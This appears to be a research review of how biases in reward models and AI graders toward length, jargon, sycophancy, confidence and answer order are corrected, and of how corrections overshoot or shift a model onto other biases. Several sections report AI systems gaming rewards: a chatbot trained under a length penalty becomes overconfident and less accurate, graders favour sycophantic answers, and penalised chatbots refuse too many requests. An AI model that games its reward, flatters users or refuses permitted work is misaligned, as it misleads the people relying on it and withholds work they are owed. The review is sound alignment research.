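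The same limit probably applies to a more targeted method. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy to a few attention heads (components that move information between words) in a model's early layers. These heads carry the user's stated opinion to the point where the model retrieves its answer. Disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. But disabling them should also stop the model from using a correct suggestion on a question it can't answer alone.

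## How much data does it take to retrain a bias away?

Retraining can change any weight in a reward model, so it isn't limited to biases that lie along one direction in the activations. The usual method is counterfactual data augmentation, in which developers add training pairs where the worse response has the biasing feature, then continue training. Published studies have added from 500 to more than 400,000 pairs, and few tried more than one amount.

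### Building a corrective pair

Bharadwaj and colleagues made their pairs from Skywork, a public collection of preference data on which their reward models had already trained. To correct a preference for jargon, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Find a pair in which neither response contains jargon, using GPT-4o to do the labelling. Suppose the question is about the benefits of exercise, and the rejected response reads "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight."
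2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response in specialist terms. The new version might begin "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".
3. Pair the rewritten response with the original winner, which stays as it was and remains the winner.
4. Train the reward model on several hundred such pairs.

No person judges the new pair, so it keeps the old pair's label, on the assumption that jargon does not make the worse response the better one.

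Suppose the winner is ahead by 1 point on quality, but the model adds 1.5 points for the jargon in the rewritten losing response. The rewritten response then leads by 0.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model gives the correct outcome a probability of only 38%, so training on this pair strongly reduces the jargon bonus. Once the bonus is gone, the probability is 73%.

Training continues past that point, however. If the model subtracted a point for jargon, the probability would rise to 88% and the training loss would fall further, because the response with jargon loses in every added pair. These pairs contain no information about where neutral is. Only a short training run, or ordinary pairs in which jargon sometimes wins, can keep the model from overshooting. Bharadwaj and colleagues mixed in 250 ordinary examples for jargon and for structure (lists and similar formatting), and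 none for the other three features.

### Five biases and at most 1,000 pairs each

They retrained four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, separately for each feature. The table shows the average change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Negative numbers in the last column mean better agreement with people.

| Feature | Corrective pairs | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration rate |
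|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | 750 | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Only the improvements on vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. The largest improvement was on vagueness, but it was measured against the judgments of three of the paper's authors, who knew what the study was about. They judged those pairs because the questions were about research on language processing, while crowd workers judged the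 pairs for four other features.

The models chose the longer response much less often, yet agreed with people only slightly more. If every changed verdict switched away from the response with the feature, the two columns together give the numbers that became right and wrong. For length, about 9 verdicts in 100 became right and 6 became wrong. People preferred the shorter response in 66% of the pairs, so switching 15 verdicts at random would have made about 10 right and 5 wrong. For jargon, 21 became right and 4 became wrong, compared with 20 and 5 for random switching.

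Retraining thus seems to have taught the models to penalize the feature largely regardless of whether it is appropriate. This works well for jargon, which people disliked in 79% of pairs, but less well for length, on which opinions were more divided.

### Correcting a bias that wasn't there

The same arithmetic explains the rise in miscalibration for structure and sycophancy. Before retraining, the reward models chose the structured response about 90% of the time, and so did people, so there was no excess to remove. By the same estimate, the penalty made about 7 verdicts in 100 wrong and corrected about 3. On sycophancy, the models already chose the agreeable response less often than people did, and the correction widened the gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues call both cases overcorrection. The intervals include zero, so either rise could be due to chance, but rises like these are expected when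 the response with the feature loses in every training pair.

The models disagreed with people on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs before retraining. They chose agreeable responses about as often as people did, or a little less, but on different pairs. Penalizing all agreement can't fix this mismatch, and removing a single direction couldn't either.

This is compatible with Fein and colleagues' finding of sycophancy in every reward model they tested. They measured whether a model gave up a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one. The questions here were matters of opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the rewritten responses validated the user's view or echoed the user's language. A reward model can fail their test without favouring this kind of phrasing.

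The AI graders GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did favour the sycophantic response, choosing it 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Corrective pairs might have helped these graders, but the study retrained only the reward models. A developer who first measured how often people chose the sycophantic response on 100 pairs would have known which models needed the other 500 pairs.

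In another run, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on 1,500 pairs at once, 500 each for length, jargon and vagueness.

| Feature | Pairs when trained alone | Fall in skew | Pairs in the pooled run | Fall in skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,000 | 15 points | 500 | 15 points |
| Jargon | 750 | 26 points | 500 | about 24 points |
| Vagueness | 1,000 | 30 points | 500 | about 23 points |

Halving the number of length pairs made no visible difference. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those pairs, because pairs made for one feature may also help with another. For example, a response rewritten in jargon probably gets longer too.

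### Four hundred thousand pairs for one bias

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, used 412,286 training pairs to correct length bias alone. They wanted to vary length and content separately, which is rarely possible with natural data because longer responses usually have more content.

Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a shorter response B. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite A to B's length while keeping its content. If the model then prefers B, its earlier choice depended on length, and B is labeled the winner over the shortened A in a new training pair. They also had GPT-4o-mini write worse versions of each response at the same length, for example by removing details, and labeled the original the winner in those pairs. Together, the rewrites vary length and content separately.

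In 23,651 of 50,000 comparisons where the preferred response was longer, changing the length reversed the reward model's choice in more than half of the tests. All 412,286 training pairs came from those 23,651 comparisons, about 17 from each, so the data are much less varied than the number of pairs suggests.

The labels are also a weakness, because Kim and colleagues replaced the original human labels with those of a reference reward model. When that model switches to B, the cause may be its length bias, or the shortening may have made A worse. A classifier filtered out rewrites that changed the meaning, but no person judged which response in the new pair was better.

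They then retrained an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model in two ways. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. LoRA, which takes less compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The first column below shows accuracy on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a much shorter response.

| Reward model | Shorter response preferred | RewardBench, ordinary chat | RewardBench, average |
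|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 24.9% | 71.8% | 48.6% |
| LoRA, same data | 24.8% | 73.2% | 49.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 49.3% | 49.1% | 50.6% |

Full fine-tuning doubled accuracy on the short responses, but only to about chance. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell to the same level, and all four RewardBench categories ended between 49% and 53%. Kim and colleagues describe this as more balanced performance with no overall loss. A less favorable interpretation is that the model had relied on length for most of its apparent skill and did little better than chance on this benchmark without it.

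The retrained reward model was more useful than the original for training a chatbot. The chatbot won 37.2% of length-adjusted comparisons against Llama 2 7B, up from 19.0% with the original reward model, and its average response was little more than half as long. Brevity alone doesn't explain the improvement, because a chatbot trained with ODIN, an earlier method for separating length from quality, wrote equally short responses and won only 12.2%. So the retrained reward model must have kept some information about quality that RewardBench did not measure.

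LoRA made no difference to the length bias, even with all 412,286 pairs. Kim and colleagues connect this to the model's final scoring layer, which stayed frozen. Adding examples does little if training can't change the weights that produce the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used LoRA and shifted their models' length preference by 15 points with 1,000 pairs, so LoRA isn't the obstacle.

### Adding data or changing the objective

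Retraining involves choosing which examples the model sees and what it is rewarded for doing with them. These choices are easy to confuse, but Zhou and colleagues tested them separately. They measured the bias sensitivity rate, which is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after someone adds a biasing feature, such as a false citation or a confident tone.

Reward models based on Qwen2.5 7B were trained with and without corrective data, under two objectives. The pairwise objective compares the preferred response with one rejected response at a time. The contrastive objective compares it with the original rejected response and its biased rewrites all at once.

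| Objective | Ordinary data only | With corrective data |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 33.3% | 14.4% |
| Contrastive | 30.4% | 12.2% |

The data lowered the rate by 18 or 19 points, while the contrastive objective lowered it by only 2 or 3. Accuracy on general benchmarks stayed about the same.

The type of data made a large difference. OffsetBias, a training set that Park, Jwa and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to correct several biases in graders at once. According to Zhou and colleagues, its examples contain general mistakes in responses and do not target particular biases. A Qwen reward model trained with it had a sensitivity rate of 29.6%, not much below the 33.3% from ordinary training. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 27.7% for OffsetBias and 9.3% for Zhou and colleagues' method. Their method had an advantage in this test because they built the training pairs and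 the benchmark from the same list of biases. They also used a different training objective, but judging by the table above, this seems to account for only a small part of the gap.

Corrective pairs can also be wrong. In one case, the rewriting model was supposed to make the worse of two responses to "I want to argue with you" look more polished, but it wrote a well-organised guide to debating that was better than the other response. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter out such pairs, and skipping this step made the trained model worse on most benchmarks. Two annotators checked 100 of the training pairs that passed the filter. They found the intended feature in 87 pairs, and in 96 they judged that the originally better response was still better.

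Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, added no data at all. They changed the objective to

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{debiasing}}$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For the second, a small network takes the difference between the reward model's activations for two responses and predicts which response has the biasing feature. The more accurate its predictions, the larger the penalty on the reward model, so the reward model learns activations from which the feature is hard to detect. The two networks train in alternation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs a label for the feature in each pair. For length, a word count provides the label, and no one has to write new responses.

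To test it on sycophancy, Li and colleagues inserted the phrase "Yes, you are right." into a chosen share of the pairs in a preference dataset. In the harshest setting, the phrase appeared in the better response 70% of the time. They measured accuracy on clean test pairs and on pairs where the worse response began with the phrase. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the clean pairs, then on the pairs with the phrase. InfoRM is an older method that compresses the activations without targeting a particular feature.

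| Contaminated training pairs | Standard training | InfoRM | New objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2% → 83.1% | 86.0% → 86.6% | 87.5% → 85.1% |
| 40% | 84.4% → 82.6% | 86.3% → 87.2% | 87.4% → 88.6% |
| 80% | 86.4% → 79.7% | 86.4% → 84.0% | 87.2% → 86.2% |

With 80% contamination, the phrase lowered the standard model's accuracy by nearly seven points and the new model's by only one. The test can't reveal overcorrection, however, because the phrase appears only on the worse response. When Li and colleagues put it mostly on worse responses in training as well, the standard model scored 82.3% on clean pairs and 90.7% on pairs with the phrase. It had evidently learned to penalise the four-word phrase, which looks like robustness on this test. Ignoring a fixed phrase is also much easier than judging whether to agree with a user.

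The new objective modestly reduced length bias, lowering the correlation between score and length from 0.533 to 0.468. The training data for that experiment was Skywork, in which the preferred responses are shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707). The standard model still gave longer responses higher scores, so this difference in the training data did not prevent the bias.

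Li and colleagues also compared their objective with deleting the biased examples, repeating Zhang and colleagues' experiment with injected preferences for bold type and lists. Deleting the examples brought both preferences close to 50%, but accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points in all four RewardBench categories. Their objective removed the preferences just as well with the examples left in, and accuracy rose in three of the four categories.

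### Studies that vary the amount

Most of these experiments used only one amount of corrective data. To find where more data stops helping, researchers need to train the same model on several amounts and compare the results.

Zhou and colleagues did this for an AI grader based on Qwen2.5 7B, varying the ratio of corrective to ordinary pairs. The last column shows the grader's average agreement with reference labels on four general benchmarks.

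| Corrective : ordinary pairs | Corrective share | Bias sensitivity rate | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 4 | 0% | 20.7% | 64.3% |
| 1 : 4 | 20% | 10.8% | 62.4% |
| 2 : 4 | 33% | 15.1% | 60.6% |
| 3 : 4 | 43% | 11.1% | 59.9% |
| 4 : 4 | 50% | 11.9% | 58.2% |

The first step halved the sensitivity rate, and larger shares brought no further improvement. General accuracy fell at every step. The 15.1% rate in the middle differs too much from its neighbours to be explained by the sampling of test items, so results probably vary by a few points between training runs. That makes the differences between 10.8%, 11.1% and 11.9% meaningless. The saturation point could be well below 20%, since there are no measurements between zero and the first step.

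Reward models showed a similar pattern, with a smaller loss of general accuracy. Training with one biased rewrite for every ordinary losing response reduced the sensitivity rate from 30.4% to 12.2%. Using four rewrites per losing response reduced it only slightly further, to 11.3%, and average accuracy on the general benchmarks dropped by about a point.

The clearest curve measured in number of examples comes from an older paper on answer-order bias, *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (Liusie, Fathullah and Gales, 2024). Averaging a language model's answers over every possible order of the options corrects this bias, but it takes two calls per question with two options and 24 with four. Liusie et al. trained a much smaller model, the student, to predict the averaged answer in one call. The training needs only questions, not human labels.

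The student's accuracy at judging which of two summaries was more coherent levelled off after about 2,000 examples. On RACE++, a set of four-option English reading-comprehension questions, the student needed 30,000 examples to match the averaged answers. At 24 calls per question, that is 720,000 calls to the larger model.

The gap between 2,000 and 30,000 probably comes more from the tasks than from the bias. On RACE++, three of the four students scored about 27% answering alone, barely above guessing. Students did much better when they also saw one uncorrected answer from the larger model. The best then reached 68.1%, above the 61.2% for the larger model's uncorrected answers and close to the 68.3% for its averaged ones. Much of the data therefore went into training a small model to read the passages well enough to judge when to override the larger model's answer. A reward model that already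 judges quality well may need far fewer examples.

Even the successful student on RACE++ remained sensitive to order. Liusie and colleagues measured how far a model's answer probabilities shifted between orderings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger model scored 0.67 and the student 0.25. On summary coherence, with a different larger model, the scores were 0.42 and 0.03.

The studies differ in what they can say about quantity:

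| Study | Corrective data | Amounts compared |
|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | 500 to 1,000 pairs per bias | One per bias, plus a pooled run |
| Kim and colleagues | 412,286 pairs | One |
| Li and colleagues | None added | Varies the contamination, not the correction |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0% to 50% of the grader's training pairs | Five for the grader, three for the reward model |
| Liusie and colleagues | Up to 30,000 questions or more | A curve for each of two tasks |

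None of these studies trains a reward model on, for example, 50, 200 and 1,000 corrective pairs and plots the remaining bias. The closest experiment added a bias instead of removing one. Zhang and colleagues injected a preference for lists, and the first 100 pairs produced most of the effect.

### What the shape of a curve means

A curve can also show why a model fails. Liu, Schwartz and Smith proposed this use in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019), a study of language models that did well on a standard test and badly on a harder one designed to expose a weakness. They trained each model on small but growing amounts of the harder data and tracked its accuracy on both tests. They distinguished three outcomes:

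- Accuracy on the hard test quickly catches up, and accuracy on the standard test holds. The model was capable all along, and its original training data simply lacked such examples.
- Accuracy on the hard test stays low. The model probably can't learn the skill from this kind of data, so collecting more is unlikely to help.
- Accuracy on the standard test falls. The new examples conflict with the old ones, or have quirks of their own that the model has picked up.

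Some of the hard tests they studied stopped being hard after slight exposure, while others remained difficult.

Zhou and colleagues' reward model fits the first outcome. Their AI grader did too at first, but it moved towards the third as the share of corrective data grew. Kim and colleagues' fully retrained model, which lost 23 points on ordinary chat, is a severe example of the third outcome.

Drawing such a curve for a reward model requires a more precise test than most studies have used. Bharadwaj and colleagues' confidence intervals are 20 to 30 points wide, which is enough to hide almost any bend in the curve. Measuring skew on thousands of machine-written pairs would be precise enough, and developers could use human judgements only for the final model.

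A flat curve may also be due to the training method rather than the model, since training may not have updated the weights that matter, as with LoRA in Kim and colleagues' study.

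## Does removing one bias push a model onto another?

Studies of corrected reward models mostly measure the targeted bias and general accuracy on a fixed benchmark. But a reward model usually has several biases, and a language model trained against it can exploit whichever remain. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for the failure in which developers remove one bias and optimisation shifts to another that is correlated with it.

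Suppose a reward model scores three answers to the same question. It adds 2 points for padding and 1.8 for a confident tone.

| Answer | True quality | Bonus | Biased score | Score without the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3 | none | 3 | 3 |
| Padded | 2 | 2 (length) | 4 | 2 |
| Overconfident | 1.5 | 1.8 (confidence) | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The padded answer wins when both bonuses apply. Without the length bonus, the overconfident answer wins, and the true quality of the winner falls from 2 to 1.5. Yet the correction did what its developers wanted, because the accurate answer now outscores the padded one. A test that compared only those two answers would show a complete success. The confidence bonus was there from the start, but it didn't change the winner while the padded answer scored higher. If the confidence bonus had been 1.4 points, the overconfident answer would have scored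 2.9, and the same correction would have made the accurate answer win.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

To see whether this happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against one of the Skywork reward models. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how each one scores relative to the others. They corrected for length by subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens:

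$$\tilde R = R_{\text{reward model}} - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tokens}}}{100}$$

They did four training runs at each penalty (0, 4 and 8), each for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback. Each model then answered 1,000 trivia questions in its own words, giving the probability that each answer was right, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The AUC in the table is the chance that a correct trivia answer had a higher stated probability than a wrong one.

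| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence, trivia | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy, trivia | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Training without a penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. With the strongest penalty, the changes in length, confidence, trivia accuracy and AUC were all statistically significant. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

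Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to hedging. Language models can write more when they are unsure because they add qualifications, and reward models tend to favour confident wording. Cutting the qualifications therefore avoids the length penalty and raises the reward model's score.

The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only four from higher confidence. The penalty may have damaged the model's ability to answer open questions directly, with the rise in confidence as a side effect. The researchers did not test directly whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after the penalty. They also used only one chatbot, one reward model and one set of prompts.

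The size of the loss is also uncertain. The 95% interval for trivia accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. A thousand questions are enough to measure a single model's accuracy to within about three points, so most of this spread must come from differences between training runs. Narrowing it much would require more training runs rather than more test questions.

Sycophancy, measured by whether the model gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it, did not change significantly in the training experiment. In a separate analysis, Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight chatbots to people who had described a conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between chatbots and prompts. A length penalty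 could therefore favour endorsement, and the training experiment can't rule this out because it didn't measure endorsement.

Other studies offer some evidence that removing one bias can push a model onto another. Miao and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, trained three other chatbots with the same kind of length penalty. The chatbots' win rates still declined late in training, apparently because they refused too many requests. Miao and colleagues showed this through examples and did not compare refusals with those of an unpenalised model. In image recognition, a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues found that correcting a network's reliance on one misleading cue increased its reliance on another.

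### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by how it changes a trained model's answers. They imagine training one model with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then comparing the two on average quality and other biased features.

| True quality | Other biased features stay the same | Another biased feature changes |
|---|---|---|
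| Rises | Successful correction | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A fix that removes one bias but introduces another is easy to mistake for a complete success. Because the answers do improve, developers have little reason to look for a new bias, and it remains in the reward for the next round of training.

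Overcorrection can happen because a correction is too strong or because the feature carries real information about quality. Developers can find out which by repeating the training with a quarter, half and three-quarters of the correction. If any of these weaker corrections beats the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is removing useful information at any strength. Fein and colleagues found newer reward models that penalise wordy answers even when correct, but nobody has run this test on them.

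The outcome can also depend on which responses developers use to fit the correction. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that follows a curve as response length increases, and fitted a straight-line correction to each of two sets of responses that differed only in average length. The line fitted to the longer set sloped upwards, and subtracting it lowered the trained model's true quality by 0.10. The other set's responses were much shorter on average, so its line sloped downwards, and subtracting it raised true quality by 0.14. Collecting more responses of either kind would only have made the estimate of the same line more precise.

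### Why a fixed test set can't tell them apart

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of responses, such as the pairs in RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated from such a set can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the developers know the true quality of every response. Their proof applies the same reward model, correction and test set to four language models, for which the correction has different results.

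In the proof, each response has a length *L*, a confidence *C* and a quality *Q*. The reward model scores it as *L* + *C* + *Q*, although only *Q* matters. The correction removes *L* and leaves *C* + *Q*. The three features are uncorrelated in the test set. None of the test results depend on which language model the developers plan to train.

In the language models' own answers, however, the features are correlated. Rewarding length also brings in whatever tends to accompany length in that model's answers. When the correction stops rewarding length, the average confidence and quality of the trained model's answers change by

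$$\Delta C = -\beta\,\rho_{LC}, \qquad \Delta Q = -\beta\,\rho_{LQ}$$

Here β is the strength of optimisation. The two ρ terms are correlations in the model's answers before training, one between length and confidence and the other between length and quality. The table shows four models with β = 1.

| Model | Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
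|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| C | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Model D's longer answers tend to be better, so the length bonus had been helping it by accident. Model C's longer answers are slightly better and also less confident, so removing the bonus makes its answers more confident and slightly worse.

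In the published proof, length and confidence are positively correlated for models B and C, so their confidence falls after the correction. This still counts as substitution because the paper's definition includes a change in either direction, but few people would object to a drop in an unwanted feature. The table reverses the sign of the correlation. The proof still holds, and confidence rises, as the name "substitution" suggests.

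Many fixed tests also miss changes in the scale of a reward model's scores, because they measure only how it ranks responses. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving the strength of optimisation. Developers can check whether a correction has done this, without labels, by comparing the standard deviation of the scores before and after it.

### How far the proof reaches

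The proof shows that a fixed test set can mislead developers, but not how often this happens. The most systematic evidence Lamparth and colleagues know of is an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models trained on data with different amounts of label noise. Wen and colleagues used other reward models as the measure of true quality. The rank correlation between a model's RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the answers it led to was 0.75 when the model picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 when it was used to train a chatbot. Fixed tests are therefore informative but far from decisive. Because these models differed in label noise, the correlations may not apply to comparisons between a reward model and its corrected version.

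The proof also requires the test responses to differ from the answers of the model in training. If developers test on that model's own answers and know β, they can weight each answer by *e*<sup>β*r*</sup>, where *r* is its reward, and predict what training will do. This works only if the sample includes the kinds of answers that training will favour. Suppose one kind makes up 0.1% of the model's answers before training, and its β*r* is 7 higher than that of the others. After training it would make up about 52%. A sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing none of this kind, and developers would need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of including at least one.

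The four models in the proof have normally distributed features and a reward that is a simple sum. Lamparth and colleagues chose these to keep the algebra exact, and their simulation with a curved reward produced the same outcomes. The proof doesn't cover corrections to the training data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. This gap is more relevant to corrective data, although they expect the same conclusion to hold. With a separate reward model, the proof depends only on the scores before and after the correction, so it should apply whether developers subtract a bias or retrain it away, provided the change in scores is the same.

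### Testing on the trained model's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that developers can identify the outcome if they measure true quality and the other biased features in the answers of both trained models. This is almost true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes, but it can help developers decide where to use their labels. They recommend using the corrected reward model either in a short training run or to pick the best of many answers, and repeating this with at least two language models from different families. They also recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

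Software can count words or hedging phrases, but a person often has to judge quality. A standard calculation gives a rough idea of how many answers need checking. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 56% to 41%, developers would need to check about 170 answers from each of the two models. For a fall from 56% to 51%, they would need to check nearly 1,600 from each. These numbers apply to a single pair of trained models, and one pair may not be enough, because results varied widely between runs in the length experiment.

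Even a good result covers only the features that developers measured. This is also true when they remove several biases at once, because the model can still shift to a bias they didn't measure.

The length calibration published by Huang and colleagues shows how fixed tests can miss a failure. It looked successful across all prompts. But in the tests with 64 answers per prompt, Lamparth and colleagues found that the answers chosen with it were significantly better than those chosen without it for only two of the five reward models, and significantly worse for two others. The differences were small, with win rates between 48.2% and 51.2%. The largest loss was in school mathematics, where accuracy with AllenAI's reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

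They then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning:

| Number of works | Available evidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | True quality fell in at least one setting |
| 12 | Answers improved, but the researchers measured too few other features |
| 13 | No measurement of answer quality that isolates the effect of the correction |

The methods of Huang and colleagues and of Fein and colleagues account for two of the five failures, both in these tests with 64 answers. The twelve include the counterfactual retraining of Kim and colleagues, and the thirteen include the sycophancy probe of Papadatos and Freedman. None of the 30 measured how confident the optimised model's answers sounded.

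Nobody collected the evidence needed to rule out substitution, but the review doesn't show that these corrections caused it. Even the five works where quality fell measured too few other features to distinguish substitution from overcorrection, so the length-penalty experiment remains the most direct evidence of substitution in a language model.

### What more preference data can't settle

Collecting more comparisons may not reveal the remaining biases either. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work showing that many different rewards can explain the same preference data, however large the sample. Suppose the longer answer in every training pair is also the more confident one, and annotators choose it 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means a reward gap of 1 point, but the data can't show how much of the gap comes from length and how much from confidence.

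| Points for length | Points for confidence | Long, confident answer beats short, hesitant one | Long, hesitant answer beats short, confident one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |

A million more pairs of the first kind would fit all three rows equally well, but about 35 pairs of the second kind would usually be enough to tell the first row from the second. Developers have to create these pairs deliberately, since a random sample from the same source would rarely contain any.

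In real data the two features are rarely perfectly correlated, so more comparisons help, but slowly. If their correlation across pairs is *r*, separating their effects takes roughly 1/(1 − *r*²) times as many pairs as it would if the features were uncorrelated. That is about 5 times as many at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times at 0.99.

Contrasting pairs also can't correct mistakes that annotators share. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) found that people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. If annotators believe that an overconfident answer is better, contrasting pairs will show that they prefer confidence, but not that the answer is wrong. To identify the error, developers need other data, such as answers that someone has checked against reliable sources.

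### When the request calls for a long answer

Longer answers are sometimes better, so correcting for length in the same way everywhere can discard useful information, much as strict grading instructions turned real differences into ties. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the right correction depends on the request. Someone who asks for an explanation for a five-year-old may want a long answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy probably wants a short one.

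Their reward model produces a quality score *q* and a length score *ℓ* for each answer *y*. Training pushes the quality score to be unrelated to length and the length score to follow it closely. A third component reads the prompt *x* and decides how much length should count:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Suppose a long answer scores 1 for quality and 1 for length, while a short answer scores 1.5 for quality and 0 for length. With a weight of 0.1 on length, the short answer wins by 1.5 to 1.1, but with a weight of 0.8, the long answer wins by 1.8 to 1.5.

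Bu and colleagues compared this method with two corrections that treat every prompt alike. One balances the training data by length, and the other, ODIN, learns separate quality and length scores and discards the length score. They trained the reward models on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions, and used each one to train a chatbot. GPT-4o then compared the chatbots' answers with those of a chatbot trained with the uncorrected reward model.

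| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when people preferred the shorter answer | Errors when people preferred the longer answer | Chatbot's answer length (tokens) | Chatbot's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 | 25% and 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 | 28% and 31% |
| Adjusted to the prompt | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 | 37% and 28% |

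Both uniform corrections more than doubled the errors on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive", but they classified them only by which answer won and didn't check whether the request called for a long answer. Any reward model that relies less on length tends to make more errors on them. The drop in overall accuracy and the losses of the chatbot trained on balanced data are better evidence that these corrections went too far.

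The prompt-dependent method avoided most of that damage. On two other datasets and with two other base models, it was more accurate than both uniform corrections every time, but more accurate than the uncorrected reward model only once. Bu and colleagues report no margins of error for the chatbots' win rates.

The method needs no extra labels because it learns each prompt's weight from the same comparisons as everything else. It therefore learns when annotators preferred longer answers, including cases where they mistook length for quality.

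## Does a correction carry over to new tasks, prompts and models, and does it last?

Developers fit a correction to one grader, using one prompt and one set of answers, and then apply it to new work. The correction works only if the bias stays the same. Researchers have tested this most directly on a simple bias, a language model's preference for particular answer options in closed questions.

### Subtracting a preference for "Yes" or "No"

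A language model answers a yes-or-no question with whichever word it finds more probable, and some models lean towards "No" whatever the question. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, correct this by subtracting the model's average preference for each option:

$$\tilde\ell_k(x) = \ell_k(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_k(x_i)$$

Here ℓ<sub>k</sub>(*x*) is the log-probability the model assigns to option *k* on question *x*, and *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub> are calibration questions. The corrected answer is the option with the highest result.

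Suppose the averages are −1.2 for "Yes" and −0.5 for "No". On a new question the model gives −0.8 for "Yes" and −0.6 for "No", so it would answer "No". Subtracting the averages gives +0.4 and −0.1, which changes the answer to "Yes". The model rated "Yes" much more likely than it usually does, but its general lean toward "No" had outweighed this.

Each answer needs to be right equally often in the calibration set. If "No" were right on most of the questions, an accurate model would have a high average for "No", and the method would penalise it for being accurate. Developers therefore need labels to balance the set.

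Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open-weight models on ten datasets with two, three or four options. Llama 3.1 8B improved most on bAbI, a reading-comprehension test. Before the correction, it gave the same answer to 91% of the questions, even though the right answers were evenly split. The correction cut that share to about 51% and raised accuracy from 59.0% to 87.9%. On four-option exam questions, the model's bias was weaker, and its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

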